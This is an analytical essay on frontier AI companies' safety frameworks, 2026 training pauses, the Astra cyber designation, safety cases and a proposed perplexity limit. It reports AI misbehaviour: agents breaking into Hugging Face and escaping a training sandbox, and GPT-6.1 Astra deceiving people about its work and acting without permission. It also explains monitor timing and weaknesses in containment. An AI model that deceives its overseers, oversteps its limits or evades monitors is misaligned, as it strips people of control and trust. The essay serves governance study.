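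OpenAI's High designation for ChatGPT agent followed in July. The company had warned in June that its models were approaching the threshold and described the safeguards it was preparing. This is roughly how an if-then commitment should work, although a month is not long to build a new safeguard.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. That designation also required OpenAI to guard against misalignment before using the model on a large scale inside the company.

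Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its 2025 policy had listed cyber operations as a capability to watch, and mentioned tiered access and phased release as measures to consider. But the policy set no cyber threshold, so it did not require this costly precaution. Amodei has since cited the delay of Mythos, among other steps, as evidence that the company makes real sacrifices for safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these steps were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to take them. Either way, when a company chooses restrictions case by case, outsiders have little basis for predicting what it will do next time.

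### Astra, from doubt to release

OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" verdict on Astra on the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of new test results, and announced it the next day. It then introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

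The framework had called for a halt to development until OpenAI specified a Critical standard. But OpenAI paused only the work that did not yet meet the new controls. Those controls were arguably the missing standard, but OpenAI wrote them after the model might already have crossed the threshold. It had expected to update the framework before that point, and instead announced a future rewrite.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a monitoring system in which detectors read the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When the detectors find something worrying, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system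 flagging a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

An hour is short compared with the 12 hours Astra needed to break through an operating system's defences in OpenAI's own test, but a model that was already in could delete files or send out stolen passwords in far less time. Monitoring of this kind is therefore better at interrupting a long attack than at preventing a quick one, so OpenAI still has to depend on isolation and on the model not attempting an attack. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of the amount used by the activity it monitored.

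OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, just under seven months after its first High designation in cyber. At the same time, it concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. By then it had resumed a large training run that it had been holding back. The safeguards had to cover both malicious users and a model acting without authorisation, and OpenAI gave evidence on both.

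Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but refusals alone aren't enough to stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past them, at least one of 20 attempts would get through about 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a request that gets past the refusals still has to pass the classifiers. But the calculation shows why OpenAI also tracks behaviour across conversations, where repeated attempts are much easier to spot than a single clever prompt, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

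To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI looked at what Astra did after an automatic reviewer rejected one of its commands. The model could stop, look for a safer way, try much the same command again, or exploit a weak setting to get round the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to circumvent the review. The doubts about tests that a model might recognise apply here too. OpenAI also gave the public version a monitor, like the one it uses internally, that can stop the model in the middle of a task.

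Most users got a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber work. OpenAI first gave the full abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex might have to review a flagged action before continuing. For customers who connect their own software to the model, a flagged task would stop.

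Limiting access was a reasonable response to an ability that helps both attackers and defenders. It gives defenders a head start, which is most valuable while few others have a comparable model. It also makes security depend on how well OpenAI vets users, and the company has said much less about its vetting than about its classifiers.

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the release because of this behavior, not because the model had reached a new level of ability. Capability thresholds can't catch this kind of problem,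 because a model can become less likely to respect limits without gaining any dangerous ability. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. That makes the cancellation less of a sacrifice than it might seem, but it also suggests that commercial and safety reasons sometimes support the same decision.

### Safety cases, and the comparison with aviation

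All these decisions depend on someone arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a safety case is that argument in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and treats each case as specific to a given context. For example, a case for using a model offline in a laboratory does not show whether it is safe to give the same model access to a company's email.

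*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as to release. A safety case written just before release would come too late for a model that could break out of its training environment.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement-learning stage of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts, each of which could support a safety case:

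- Alignment training should avoid rewarding a model for cheating. Developers should also track whether a model recognises tests, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. The automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, since otherwise the model could learn to make its reasoning look good.
- Containment should withstand attacks by the developer's own models. OpenAI suggests using versions from the current training run to search for gaps, after checking that this is safe.
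- Monitoring should pause a run automatically when it detects serious misbehaviour, and developers should store records of what the agents did where nobody can alter them.

The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of a finished model, and they aren't binding. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. Mowshowitz doesn't know whether the proposal would be enough, but thinks fully carrying it out would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice.

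Designers of large airliners usually aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. Engineers calculate this rate from the known failure rates of parts, because nobody can fly the aircraft for the roughly three billion failure-free hours needed to show it directly. For example, if two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

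AI developers can't yet do this calculation because they don't know how often each layer of protection fails, and the layers aren't independent. A model skilled enough to break out of its containment may also be skilled enough to disable the monitor, so multiplying the two failure rates would underestimate the chance that both fail. Experience with one model is also a poor guide to the next, which may have new abilities. And unlike an aircraft part, a model may work out that it is being tested, which makes its test results less reliable.

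This is a strong objection to treating an AI safety case as proof, but not to writing one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August shows what a developer can do now. Its argument about misaligned models has eight main claims, each with a rough degree of confidence. Claim 3, for instance, is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of how they behave. Each line alone supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

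Four modest reasons can make a strong case if they are fairly independent, but these may not be. Two of them depend on Anthropic having been able to recognise misalignment when it looked for it, in earlier models and in the current ones. If models can hide misalignment, both reasons fail. Anthropic's report lists a related limitation, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The conclusion these four reasons support matters a great deal, because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

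Readers can find that weak point only because Anthropic wrote the argument down. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had also introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before release. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A good safety case needs these kinds of evidence, but an outside reviewer with access to the full case and no stake in the release could judge better than OpenAI's leadership whether the evidence is enough.

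## Can one developer hold back while its rivals go on?

A developer can hold back alone for a few weeks, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. No frontier developer is known to have held back for many months while a rival overtook it, and the companies' own rules mostly don't require this. Anthropic's policy came closest to requiring it until February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause. By the end of November, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for rules that would apply to every frontier developer.

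### Two companies and one decision

Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to wait for better safeguards or go on to a more capable model. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B waits | B goes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by going on. If B goes on, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by going on. A therefore does better by going on in either case, and so does B. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is a collective action problem, known in this two-player form as the prisoner's dilemma.

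If the companies decide only once, it doesn't help A to know what B is doing, because A would still rather have 4 than 3. Verification starts to matter when the decision repeats and each company can respond to the other. Say they choose every month for ten months, and each waits only as long as it sees the other waiting. A company that waits throughout earns 30. One that secretly goes on earns 4 a month until the other notices, and 1 a month after that. It ends up with 13 if the other notices after one month, 28 after six months and 31 after seven. Cheating therefore leaves a company better off only if it stays hidden for seven months or more. Verification can be imperfect as long as it exposes cheating quickly enough. It has to be faster if AI is doing much of the research, because a short head start might then become permanent.

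The most doubtful number in the table is the 4 for going on while the rival waits. A company that believes racing ahead could end in catastrophe might value that outcome at only 2. It would then prefer to wait if its rival waited too, and would go on only for fear that the rival wouldn't. If A thinks B will wait with probability p, A expects 3p from waiting and 2p + (1 − p) from going on, so waiting is better whenever p is above one half. In this version, verification is enough to get both companies to wait, without threats.

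OpenAI and Anthropic both describe themselves as companies of this second kind. If they are right, much of the problem is that neither can see what the other is doing. But some developer may prefer the 4, and checking on that developer won't change that preference.

### What the frameworks allow when a rival is less careful

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival did. It must also announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, stay more protective than the rival, and share information that supports its claim to be so.

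The reasoning behind this clause works best for misuse. If a criminal can already get the same help from another company's model, blocking him at OpenAI achieves little. The reasoning is much weaker for a model that causes harm by itself. One company's carelessness doesn't make another's model safer, so if two companies each run a 1% risk that a model escapes their control, the total risk is about 2%.

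Google DeepMind's provision for security is looser than OpenAI's. OpenAI has to stay more protective than a careless rival, while Google may only match the security that others apply to similar models.

Anthropic's competitor commitments, in an appendix to the February 2026 policy, mostly run in the other direction. They say when Anthropic will do more than its basic plan requires:

- **Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
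- **Careful competitors.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection. It will delay as needed until it does.
- **A better safeguard elsewhere.** If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

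The February text defined a "highly capable" model as one that could double the pace of AI progress, which is a demanding condition. In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was about that fast, so the commitments may already apply.

But neither promise to delay covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and some are more careful than others. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and it can't have strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. According to the appendix, Anthropic will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. In the second version of the table, waiting was the better choice for A if it thought B was more likely than not to wait. But without a clear lead, Anthropic promises to wait only when it is nearly certain that all its competitors are careful, so it is free to go on when in doubt.

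### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

According to GovAI, the old pledge had an exception from the first version of the policy, in 2023. It then covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much easier to invoke. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

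Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic used to commit to a high level of future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them. It now commits to a lower level and promises more only if others do more or if it has a clear lead. Security that could stop a state from stealing a model's weights is now a recommendation for the industry instead of a company commitment. The existing protections for biological and chemical weapons stayed in place.

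In its announcement, Anthropic said three things had together made the old design unworkable. First, it had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead its models entered a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer argue that the risk was low but couldn't show that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report's finding that the strictest grade of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. The company could have defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

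Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave his own reasons for it in a longer and much more enthusiastic account than the announcement. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023. He says its main goals were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a unilateral pause was never one of them. In its first post on the subject, METR had already said that a developer might keep scaling if others' progress was too dangerous, provided the developer openly admitted that doing so was no longer safe.

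Karnofsky thinks the policy succeeded where its goal was within reach. Making a model hard to jailbreak takes work from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts that Anthropic would have managed it without a requirement that everyone had to meet. The next level, which called for securing the weights against states, had the opposite effect. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to meet the requirement by then without stopping development, possibly for years. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to work, or improve security bit by bit and hope the requirement didn't arrive soon. He also felt that the rule was distorting Anthropic's risk assessments, because assessors have a strong reason not to admit that a model has crossed a line if admitting it means shutting down the business.

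Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone. More than nine months after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large trial. A company that paused because of such inconclusive evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm. Karnofsky doesn't rule out that a lone pause could someday be the best way to warn others, but he doesn't want a company to be bound to one by a commitment it made years earlier.

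The policy describes the race as a collective action problem, which the right agreement could in principle solve. Karnofsky is more pessimistic. He says he doesn't think of it as a coordination problem and doesn't find it plausible that the other developers would slow down too. He thinks some of them prefer the outcome marked 4 in the table.

Critics object first that Anthropic dropped a pledge many people had taken as binding, and some complained that the company had let it look firmer than it was. Karnofsky partly concedes this and says Anthropic is responsible for the impression. GovAI adds that the pledge was useful even with its exception, because breaking it openly would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would draw much less. Other companies copied Anthropic's policy in 2023,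 and they may now copy its retreat without adopting the new reporting that came with it.

GovAI also argues that if only collective action will work, as Anthropic claims, the company should have been pushing harder for strong regulation. It says Anthropic could also have made more commitments that require little sacrifice and don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability.

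Even so, GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, moved from a rather negative first reaction to a cautiously favourable one. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer dropping the pledge and explaining why to the two alternatives they consider. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own share of the risk was small. They think whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and what other companies do next.

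GovAI is right that an honest policy is better than a promise nobody intends to keep. But Anthropic restructured the policy, in its own words, "before we reach these higher levels", and so before the promise could require any sacrifice. Outsiders could reasonably expect the same of any voluntary commitment that is about to become harder to keep. Karnofsky says that neither the old policy nor the new one could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

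### The pauses of 2026

Six months after the rewrite, frontier developers began to pause.

| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement-learning training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | OpenAI | Work on Astra that didn't meet its new controls | Until the work met them |
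| By 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations, and its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
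| By November | Anthropic | Use of a new model to help build later ones | 14 days |

OpenAI's August pauses followed the Hugging Face break-in and the discovery that Astra might have reached Critical. Anthropic's came after its own models breached real organisations during badly configured tests. The September pause followed another containment failure, in which an agent escaped its training sandbox (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

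Anthropic's last two measures differ in that they impose a delay before anything has gone wrong with the new model. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to strengthen security and alignment. The 14-day wait addresses the danger that a misaligned model could influence its successors before anyone notices. Two weeks is a short time to find a problem that a model may be hiding, but it is nearly five times as long as Apollo Research had to test Astra.

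These pauses disprove the strongest version of the argument for the February rewrite, because they show that a leading developer can stop important work for weeks without losing its place. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by November, about two months after it cancelled GPT-6.1. Anthropic delayed its next model even though nothing in its competitor commitments clearly required it to, so its written policy was a poor guide to what the company would do.

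The pauses are much weaker evidence about a long delay. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every four months. If a rival kept to that pace while another company stood still, the rival's time horizon would grow by about 27% in six weeks and eightfold in a year. Anthropic's delay sets it back less than this, since the company can work on other things while pretraining waits. Open-weight models add to the pressure, since AISI found the best ones only four to seven months behind closed models in cyber tests. A developer that stopped for much longer than that might find comparable abilities free to download.

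The companies also weren't entirely alone in pausing, since OpenAI and Anthropic had embarrassing incidents in the same summer and cut back at about the same time. Each decided for itself when its pause would end, and used most of its pauses to fix a specific fault, such as a leaky test environment. Holding back is harder for a company that has no fault to fix but can't show that its next model is safe, while a competitor trains a similar one.

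NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost, but the complaint is still believable, and it describes the uncertainty that makes waiting unattractive in the second version of the table.

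GovAI had suggested that a pause could be a credible signal and prompt others to act, while Karnofsky feared it would look like a false alarm. Events in the autumn fit GovAI's view somewhat better, since the heads of both companies called for a shared slowdown within weeks after the pauses. But the pauses came after public break-ins, which were alarming enough by themselves. Karnofsky was worried about pausing without that kind of evidence, which nobody has tried.

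### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, before their chief executives had spoken up, 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. OpenAI's later proposals built on this and other earlier calls. The letter doesn't bind the signers' employers, but it is some evidence that many people inside these companies would rather wait if others did.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was advancing faster than researchers' ability to understand and control it, and proposed three steps: developers would give outside evaluators a place inside the company, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. The first step is the only one a company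 can take alone, and the one that would let companies verify each other's conduct.

In his April statement of OpenAI's principles, Altman wrote that no AI lab could ensure a good future alone. He expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". He didn't say what would start such a period.

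In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued for a common measure of how capable models are becoming. He included OpenAI's own scores, even though they show competitors where the company stands. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, set by that measure and others, and on what they must achieve before going past it, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. He thinks this is urgent because he doesn't expect AI's help with monitoring to keep up with the speed-up he foresees from 2027, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

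Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their argument that even with perfect alignment, something vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control". They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of thresholds. At the first threshold, developers should have to show that people can still monitor what models do.

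Limiting AI's abilities relative to people's is a new idea. In principle, preparedness frameworks allow any ability if the safeguards are good enough. Altman and Brockman would keep a limit even with good safeguards, because a system that does what its makers want could still leave everyone else unable to understand or overrule its decisions. OpenAI still calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the proposed limit would rise over time, and people will argue about who decides when to raise it.

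On the same day, Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced systems, Republic World reports. A law addresses the problem in the table more directly than an agreement between companies, because it changes the payoffs for a developer that would rather race. It also settles any doubt about whether competition law lets rivals agree to slow down. But a national law leaves foreign developers free to continue, which is why Amodei's September essay also called for global cooperation.

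### How perplexity works

At each step in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how high a probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, the formula, which brenocon explains in *Perplexity as branching factor; as Shannon diversity index*, is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)),

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first actual token, p₂ to the second, and so on. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these come to 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1, so lower is better.

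OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, called the cross-entropy loss. In the example, it is ln 4, or about 1.39. The table gives the scores reported from Pachocki's essay. The middle column, calculated from those scores assuming natural logarithms, shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model with that score gives to the correct next token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the actual token | What OpenAI's models could do |
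| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason usefully step by step |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Show major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Begin to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The score rose by about ten percentage points between the first ChatGPT and models that solve open problems in mathematics. Nobody worked out in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki doesn't claim to know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he expects something important and says developers may not be testing for it yet.

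The best argument for a limit on perplexity is that it would make developers stop and look before the next range of unknown abilities, whereas a capability threshold works only for a danger that somebody has thought of and can test. Better algorithms steadily weaken a cap on computing power, but a developer can't get round a perplexity limit by training more efficiently, because perplexity measures the result of training. Developers also track the loss, from which perplexity is calculated, throughout a training run, so they could stop at the limit without waiting for a finished model.

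### Why companies' scores are hard to compare

Companies split text into tokens in different ways. Suppose a second model splits the three-token text above into six tokens and gives the whole text the same probability, 1/64. It has predicted the text as well as the first model, but its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, which is 2, so it looks twice as good.

Token counts are hard to compare between the two leading companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit based on them. A developer near the limit could also gain room by switching to longer tokens.

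The arithmetic is easy to correct. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* adjusts scores to a common set of tokens, starting from the total loss, which is the number of tokens times the log-perplexity. The second model's total loss is 6 × ln 2. Dividing that by the first model's three tokens gives ln 4, so both models have a perplexity of 4.

Agreeing on the text is harder. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A rival's model might do worse on that code just because it had seen less code written in OpenAI's style. A common test would need text that no company had trained on and that favored none of them. An outside body would probably have to hold the text.

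Pachocki acknowledges the problem of different data, and Mint's *Explained* lists three other weaknesses that he names. First, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Second, nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Near that floor, small improvements in the score would mean large gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability. Third, perplexity doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers.

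The last of these is the most serious. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over much of that period, METR's time horizon for OpenAI's models grew about sixtyfold. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that growth. It would also encourage developers to put more effort into the later stages of training, where perplexity wouldn't measure their progress. Pachocki proposes "other measurements" alongside perplexity, and how well a limit worked would depend heavily on what they are.

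Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI's growth, suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but admits that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Both points are easy to check if OpenAI publishes more detail. Mowshowitz still finds the measure very useful. So does a METR employee he quotes, who prefers it to measuring computing power because so much recent progress has come from efficiency.

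### What the proposal leaves out

OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be. Constantin notes that the November post also leaves out who would check that developers obeyed and what would happen to one that didn't. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that Pachocki had not specified the milestone for passing the limit, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

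These gaps matter more than the choice of measure. In the ten-month example, an agreement held only because each company would notice cheating within six months and respond. Under OpenAI's proposal, each company would presumably report its own score on its own data, and nobody has a set response to cheating. A developer could exceed the limit in an internal model for months before a release revealed it. Outside evaluators with access to training runs could shorten that time considerably, and Amodei and Altman have both offered to give them access.

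The limit would also have to cover enough developers. Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit would all need to accept the same measurements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief has said the companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Developers of open-weight models would also have to join, or an agreement among the leaders would mainly give the others time to catch up.

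Altman calls the plan a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI could settle one of those details on its own by naming the score at which it thinks the first limit should be set. It may not have much time to do this, because its graph already includes an unreleased model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2.

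## Have the companies kept to their frameworks?

As far as outsiders can tell, frontier developers have mostly kept to the wording of their preparedness frameworks. But that wording often requires little, and some disputes are about what it means. The worst failure so far, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, came from a part of OpenAI's work that its framework barely covered.

### How strong are the promises?

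*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how well each framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Almost every company lost marks because it set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, named no level of ability at which it would pause development, and had no systematic way to look for unknown risks.

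METR had found that eight of the twelve companies it reviewed had conditions for halting development. The two results probably differ because METR recorded only whether such conditions existed, while Stelling and colleagues required them to be specific.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies more broadly. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of eight outside experts used 35 indicators in six areas, some of which concern conduct, such as how a company treats whistleblowers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of very capable AI. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so its choice of indicators deserves a close look, although the panel gave the grades.

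Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined only what the text of OpenAI's April 2025 framework demands, encourages, allows or forbids. They concluded in their title that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". They found that it calls for evaluations of only a small minority of known AI risks and lets the chief executive release models that exceed its thresholds. The first finding is less damning than it sounds, because their catalogue of AI risks includes discrimination and loss of privacy, which OpenAI never meant the framework to cover. The second is harder to rebut, because the leaders who can overrule OpenAI's safety advisers also want to release the product.

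Grading a company's framework can't show what the company does. A grader would mark Anthropic's policy down for having no cyber threshold, yet the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities. OpenAI's framework had all nine of METR's elements when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. A company can also lose marks for being honest, if it replaces a promise it doesn't expect to keep with a weaker one that it does.

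### Late reports from Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, labelling it "experimental", and opened it to free users within days. About three weeks after the release, it published a model card, a short report on the model. Critics said the card had too little detail to show whether Google had kept its safety commitments. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including some by outside testers.

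The Seoul text commits companies to public transparency but sets no deadline, so the delay probably didn't breach its wording. The delay still defeated much of the purpose, because a safety report is most useful before people start using the model, and labeling the model "experimental" doesn't change what it can do once the public has access.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report at all, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised in public. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results until a model card appeared about six weeks later. xAI had also missed a deadline of its own. In February 2025 it published a draft framework and said a revised version would follow within three months. The final version came out in August. This is a small failure, but it is the clearest one among these cases,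 because xAI chose the date itself and nobody disputes what the promise meant.

### Anthropic's security standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed ASL-3, the security standard it was about to apply to that model. The new version no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that handle the model's weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, complained that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it.

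Anthropic had recorded the change in its public version log, and the policy allowed amendments with the board's approval. So Anthropic broke no rule, and when it released Opus 4 it could say that it met its standard. Greenblatt's complaint is still fair. An if-then commitment is useful because the developer chooses the safeguard before it knows how inconvenient the safeguard will be. Meeting the standard proves much less if the developer can change it in the week it falls due.

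### GPT-5.3-Codex and the preparedness team

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cybersecurity capability, so its framework called for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of using and releasing the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. On its reading, these safeguards are necessary only if a model combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without direction. OpenAI said that its indirect tests showed no long-range autonomy and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. The critics answered that the requirement for High cyber models contains no such condition, and that OpenAI had no definitive test of autonomy. The critics' reading fits the text better. The autonomy condition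 is sensible, since a model that can't act alone for long has less chance to do damage, but OpenAI should have written it into the framework before relying on it.

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July is about staffing. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that the work was divided among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

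These accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on whether several specialists under one manager amount to a team. OpenAI could produce the reports its framework requires under either arrangement. The risk is that nobody below Jain is responsible for dangers that involve more than one speciality, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's security staff identified it as an intrusion but took weeks to see that it was also a failure of alignment.

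### What happened at Hugging Face

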